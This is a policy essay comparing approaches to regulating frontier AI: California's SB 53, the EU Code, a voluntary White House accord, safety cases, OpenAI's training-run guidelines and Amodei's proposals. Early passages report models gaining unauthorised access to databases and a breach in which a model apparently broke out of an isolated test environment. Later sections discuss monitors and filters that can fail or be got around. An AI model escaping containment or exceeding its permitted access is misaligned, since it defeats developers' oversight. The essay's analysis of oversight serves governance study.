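Like Anthropic, OpenAI wrote a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both California's and Europe's rules. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models used internally that might circumvent oversight.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment research institute, reviewed California's approach a year after SB 53 passed. In that year, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Yet California still had to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also calls for better outside evaluation and for preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. The law had been in force for only ten months, too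 short a time to tell whether it had made models safer.

Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach shows why it may not. Under California's law, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury. Nobody reported any injuries from the breach, so the most relevant category is probably a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls. Lawyers could dispute whether breaking out of an isolated test environment is deceptive. The EU Code, by contrast, treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody is hurt.

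*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), raises a different objection. Any change to SB 53's definitions needs approval from California's legislature, which passes hundreds of bills a year. Congress passes far fewer, so ARI wants a federal law to let agencies set standards themselves and hold companies to them.

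### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord with four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that federal legislation could follow.

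On 3 December, Reuters reported deadlines for implementing the accord. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord is a management-based standard without legal penalties. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own policies, but not whether those policies meet a common minimum. A company that chooses and pays its auditor may also prefer a lenient one, as some developers did with New Zealand's private building certifiers. Minimum standards would limit this problem if they specified what evidence auditors must examine themselves, such as monitoring logs and raw test results.

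### What goes into a safety case

A developer can follow its safety framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if the framework's thresholds are too high. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that a safety case must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and senior managers or a regulator decide whether to go ahead. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise.

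A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary model:

- The *claim*, or objective, states what "safe enough" means. In the illustration, the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million a year.
- The *argument* connects the claim to smaller claims that a reviewer can examine. Here it is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries.
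- The *evidence* supports each smaller claim. It includes capability tests, expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous, and a report from outside testers who attacked the model.
- The *scope* describes the system, its setting and the conditions under which the argument holds. The imaginary model took 10^26 FLOP to pretrain, and anyone with a free account can use it through a programming interface.

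A claim about a yearly probability looks like a performance standard, but nobody could measure the result, as with rare reactor accidents. In practice, the regulator can check only the argument and evidence for the claim, as with a management-based standard.

The scope also determines when the developer must write a new case. In the illustration, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and surrounding software, and for further training that uses up to 10 percent of the pretraining compute. Once either allowance is used up, the old case no longer applies. The second allowance may be far too large. For a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, it would be 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a whole model at the EU's threshold. Better software could also produce a year's expected gains in a few weeks, and the developer would find out only by testing the model again.

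### A safety case for a chat product that becomes an agent

Suppose a developer wants to release a model as a chat product and claims that criminals will use it to carry out fewer than one additional serious cyberattack a year (an invented figure).

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Chat product | Agent that can run commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misuse each year | Records from earlier products | 2,000 | 2,000 |
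| Share that get past the filter | Testers' attempts to defeat it | 5% | 5% |
| Share of those that lead to a serious attack | A trial in which people carried out the model's instructions by hand | 0.5% | 10% |
| Expected serious attacks a year | The three figures multiplied together | 0.5 | 10 |

For the chat product, the expected number is half the limit. The developer then gives the same model a command line and lets it work by itself for hours. The third step no longer holds, because people in the trial had to type each command and correct their own mistakes. The agent does this work for them and can detect at once whether an attack has failed. If one successful attempt at misuse in ten now leads to a serious attack, the expected number rises to ten a year. To bring that number back below one, the filter would have to stop more than 99.5 percent of attempts instead of 95 percent.

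The second step needs checking too. Testers tried to get single harmful requests past the filter, but a criminal could give the agent a series of small tasks that each look harmless. The records of past misuse may still be useful, although a more capable product might attract more criminals.

A specific rule requiring filters to stop 95 percent of harmful requests in a standard test would not reveal the problem, because the agent has the same filter as the chat product and would pass. The safety case reveals the problem if its scope is limited to "chat only, with no tools". A good scope would also require a review if the developer raised the limit on how long the model could work, let customers fine-tune it, or learned of a new way around the filter.

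A customer can change a model's deployment surface by connecting it to new tools through a programming interface, and the developer may not know. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes one answer, which is for governments to require companies that host models, businesses that offer them and even users to secure the systems they control. The developer could also permit use of the model only under the conditions its safety case depends on.

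All the evidence in this example comes from the developer, and the argument has little room for error. If each of the three figures for the chat product were 30 percent higher than estimated, the expected number of attacks would more than double, to 1.1, and the claim would be false. A reviewer without access to the original data could not detect such errors, a difficulty the auditors of PG&E's gas lines also had. A reviewer with little time should therefore repeat the test behind the weakest figure instead of reading every page of the report.

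### Safety cases or specific rules

Buhl and colleagues consider safety cases preferable to specific rules when experts cannot yet specify adequate practices, rules are slow to change, companies know much more than the regulator, and the danger is high. It also helps if the law covers only a few companies that can afford to prepare them. They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI, though experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

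Specific rules are easier to enforce consistently, and outsiders can scrutinise them. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and officials may reach different conclusions about similar cases. A regulator needs experts to write a specific rule, but checking compliance is then fairly simple. With safety cases, the regulator needs experts for every review.

Companies can try to influence either system, by lobbying publicly to weaken a specific rule or by persuading an official to be lenient about one safety case. Buhl and colleagues add that a regulator that never has to decide what good practice is may depend on companies for its knowledge. The pool of independent experts is already small. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These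 moves are not improper, but a government that relies on outside reviewers will often hire people who used to work for developers or soon will.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is also little evidence from any industry that safety cases prevent accidents, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Some critics think safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is so hard to write and review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about using them for frontier AI "nascent".

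Regulators can combine performance-based and prescriptive rules. Britain's offshore rules, for example, require both safety cases and shut-off valves. For AI, regulators could now set specific rules on deadlines for reporting incidents and on keeping tamper-proof logs. Safety cases are better suited to judging whether an agent's safeguards are adequate, because a test written this year may not suit next year's agents.

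### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new levels of ability bring new complexity.

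*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines. The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it, and monitors the run. A team member who did not write the case then looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a *dissent report*. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run.

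If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause all affected runs at once if it discovers something that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. Auditors must have enough access to verify the case's content, and the company must publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

Most of this is management-based, but the automatic pause is a prescriptive standard. It should outlast changes in architecture because it does not depend on how the model works, and an auditor could check it against the logs. It still depends on monitors that raise the right alerts. If the monitors were less sensitive to a new kind of model, a run that should have paused could continue, and the logs would show no violation.

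Because each reviewer has a separate veto, any one of them can stop the run. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 50 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices it and stops the run is 87.5 percent. If stopping the run required a majority, the chance would be 50 percent. But the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they may all miss the same flaw or feel the same pressure to continue. Unlike Britain's offshore rules, OpenAI's guidelines do not require any outsider to approve the case. Bu reports that the company was still putting the guidelines into practice internally.

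### When principles should become rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that legislators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure. Regulators would closely supervise how developers apply these principles and would urgently hire more experts. As everyone learned which practices worked, regulators would turn more of the principles into specific rules, such as an obligation to use a particular testing protocol. The argument assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best able to improve those practices. OpenAI similarly wants governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

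One objection is that a regulator cannot show that a company has broken a duty to be "safe and secure" until something goes wrong. Schuett and colleagues rely on close supervision to prevent this. But a regulator cannot supervise closely until it has the experts it needs, so the principles would be weakest in the first years, when developers have the most freedom. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring companies to write down how they interpret each principle and then holding them to it. California holds companies to their interpretations but sets few limits on how vague those can be.

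Principles may also never become rules. A statute could require the regulator to decide, by a fixed date, which practices are mature enough to make compulsory, and to explain publicly why it left out the others. A practice that every leading developer already uses and that auditors can check would be a good candidate. Tests for dangerous abilities should probably stay in guidance, because they quickly become outdated as models improve.

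Coglianese and Crum see less need for common rules, even later on, because AI's uses vary so much. Their argument is strong for AI as a whole, which includes medical scanners, hiring software and chatbots, but weaker for catastrophic risks from frontier models. Only a few companies build these models, and the EU Code lists the same four dangers for all of them to consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A regulator could require every company to assess those dangers in comparable ways and still let each choose its own safeguards.

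### Private regulators and federal rules

Another way to keep detailed rules up to date is to delegate them to private regulators. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to write and enforce the detailed rules. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke a regulator's licence if its clients failed to achieve the outcomes. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

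Competition among private regulators could produce better rules, but it could also reward leniency. Suppose a regulator could earn an extra $10 million a year by being lenient, and losing its licence would cost it $200 million. Leniency would be profitable unless the government had at least a 5 percent chance each year of detecting it. Disasters that happen less than once in 20 years would not reveal it often enough. The government would have to check some of the regulators' decisions itself, so it would need many of the experts the system was supposed to make unnecessary. It could compare the regulators' results much more easily for driverless cars, which have frequent minor crashes.

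ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for the government to check AI developers first, because no independent market for this work exists yet. Approved private assessors could gradually take over the checks, but they would not replace the government, which would keep the power to act if they failed. ARI also wants Congress to create binding standards that developers do not set alone, require substantial testing before and after release, and establish a clear procedure for restricting dangerous models.

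The last demand is a response to federal intervention in model releases. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. This amounted to a licensing system without written rules. Officials with such discretion can respond quickly to a new danger, but companies cannot know what they must do, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally.

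ARI cites the three leading developers' record of weakening or working around their own commitments. It also argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is a fair criticism of the American laws, but the EU Act does require developers to mitigate systemic risks. Europe's experience suggests that a binding duty is not enough by itself, because someone would still have to decide which tests count as the "substantive" evaluation ARI calls for.

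### Amodei's November 2026 proposals

Some developers now ask for binding rules. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more detailed outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole industry. The proposals mix several types of standard.

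| Part of the proposal | Type of standard | What could go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments | Management-based | The methods, though the duty should last |
| Outside testing and audits | Performance standard if failing a test blocks release; otherwise management-based | The tests and pass marks |
| Evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's | Prescriptive | Little, unless important work moves beyond their access |
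| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Prescriptive | The length of the wait and the meaning of "much stronger" |
| Government power to block risky training | A discretionary power, not yet a standard | The criteria for using it |

Embedded evaluators address the problem of depending on the developer's information. They could watch tests as they run, talk to staff and ask for results left out of the final report. They could also become too friendly with the staff they work beside every day. Rotating them between companies and having them report directly to the government would reduce that risk. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

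The waiting period is easy to check. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations of much stronger models a year, and a 60-day wait would allow about six. If each generation were one and a half times as good as the last by some measure, a year's progress would be about fivefold with the 90-day wait and elevenfold with the 60-day wait. But the rule would not limit how much better each generation was. A company might also avoid the wait by using a series of models that each fell just short of "much stronger". Legislators would again need a proxy for capability, with the same problems as training compute or test scores.

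In June 2026, Amodei compared AI with aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. The tests would be the hardest part of such a system to keep current. Aviation regulators can test an engine against requirements that stay meaningful for many years, but OpenAI has had to replace some of its capability tests after a single generation of models.

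Regulators cannot easily compare OpenAI's High level with Anthropic's ASL-3 because the two are defined differently. A common federal scale of hazards would help. Congress could authorise an agency to define levels by the harm a model makes possible, such as an attack on a well-defended power grid, and to publish the tests separately. The levels would work as a performance standard, and the agency could replace a test that had become too easy to distinguish between models without changing the levels. Companies would still argue about which level a new model had reached, but they would be using the same scale.

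Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and audits more easily than a small rival can. Limiting the expensive requirements to the few developers near the frontier would address much of this concern. Other critics doubt that the plan is strict enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

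Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees with Amodei about the role of the courts and the states. Under the proposal, a company that complied with the new law could still have to pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. This general duty would cover dangers the tests had missed, though mostly after they had caused harm. Federal law would also set a minimum in most areas and leave states free to require more. If Congress instead barred states from adding requirements and then let its own law go out of date, as the government did with its rules for liquefied natural gas, nobody else could fill the gaps.
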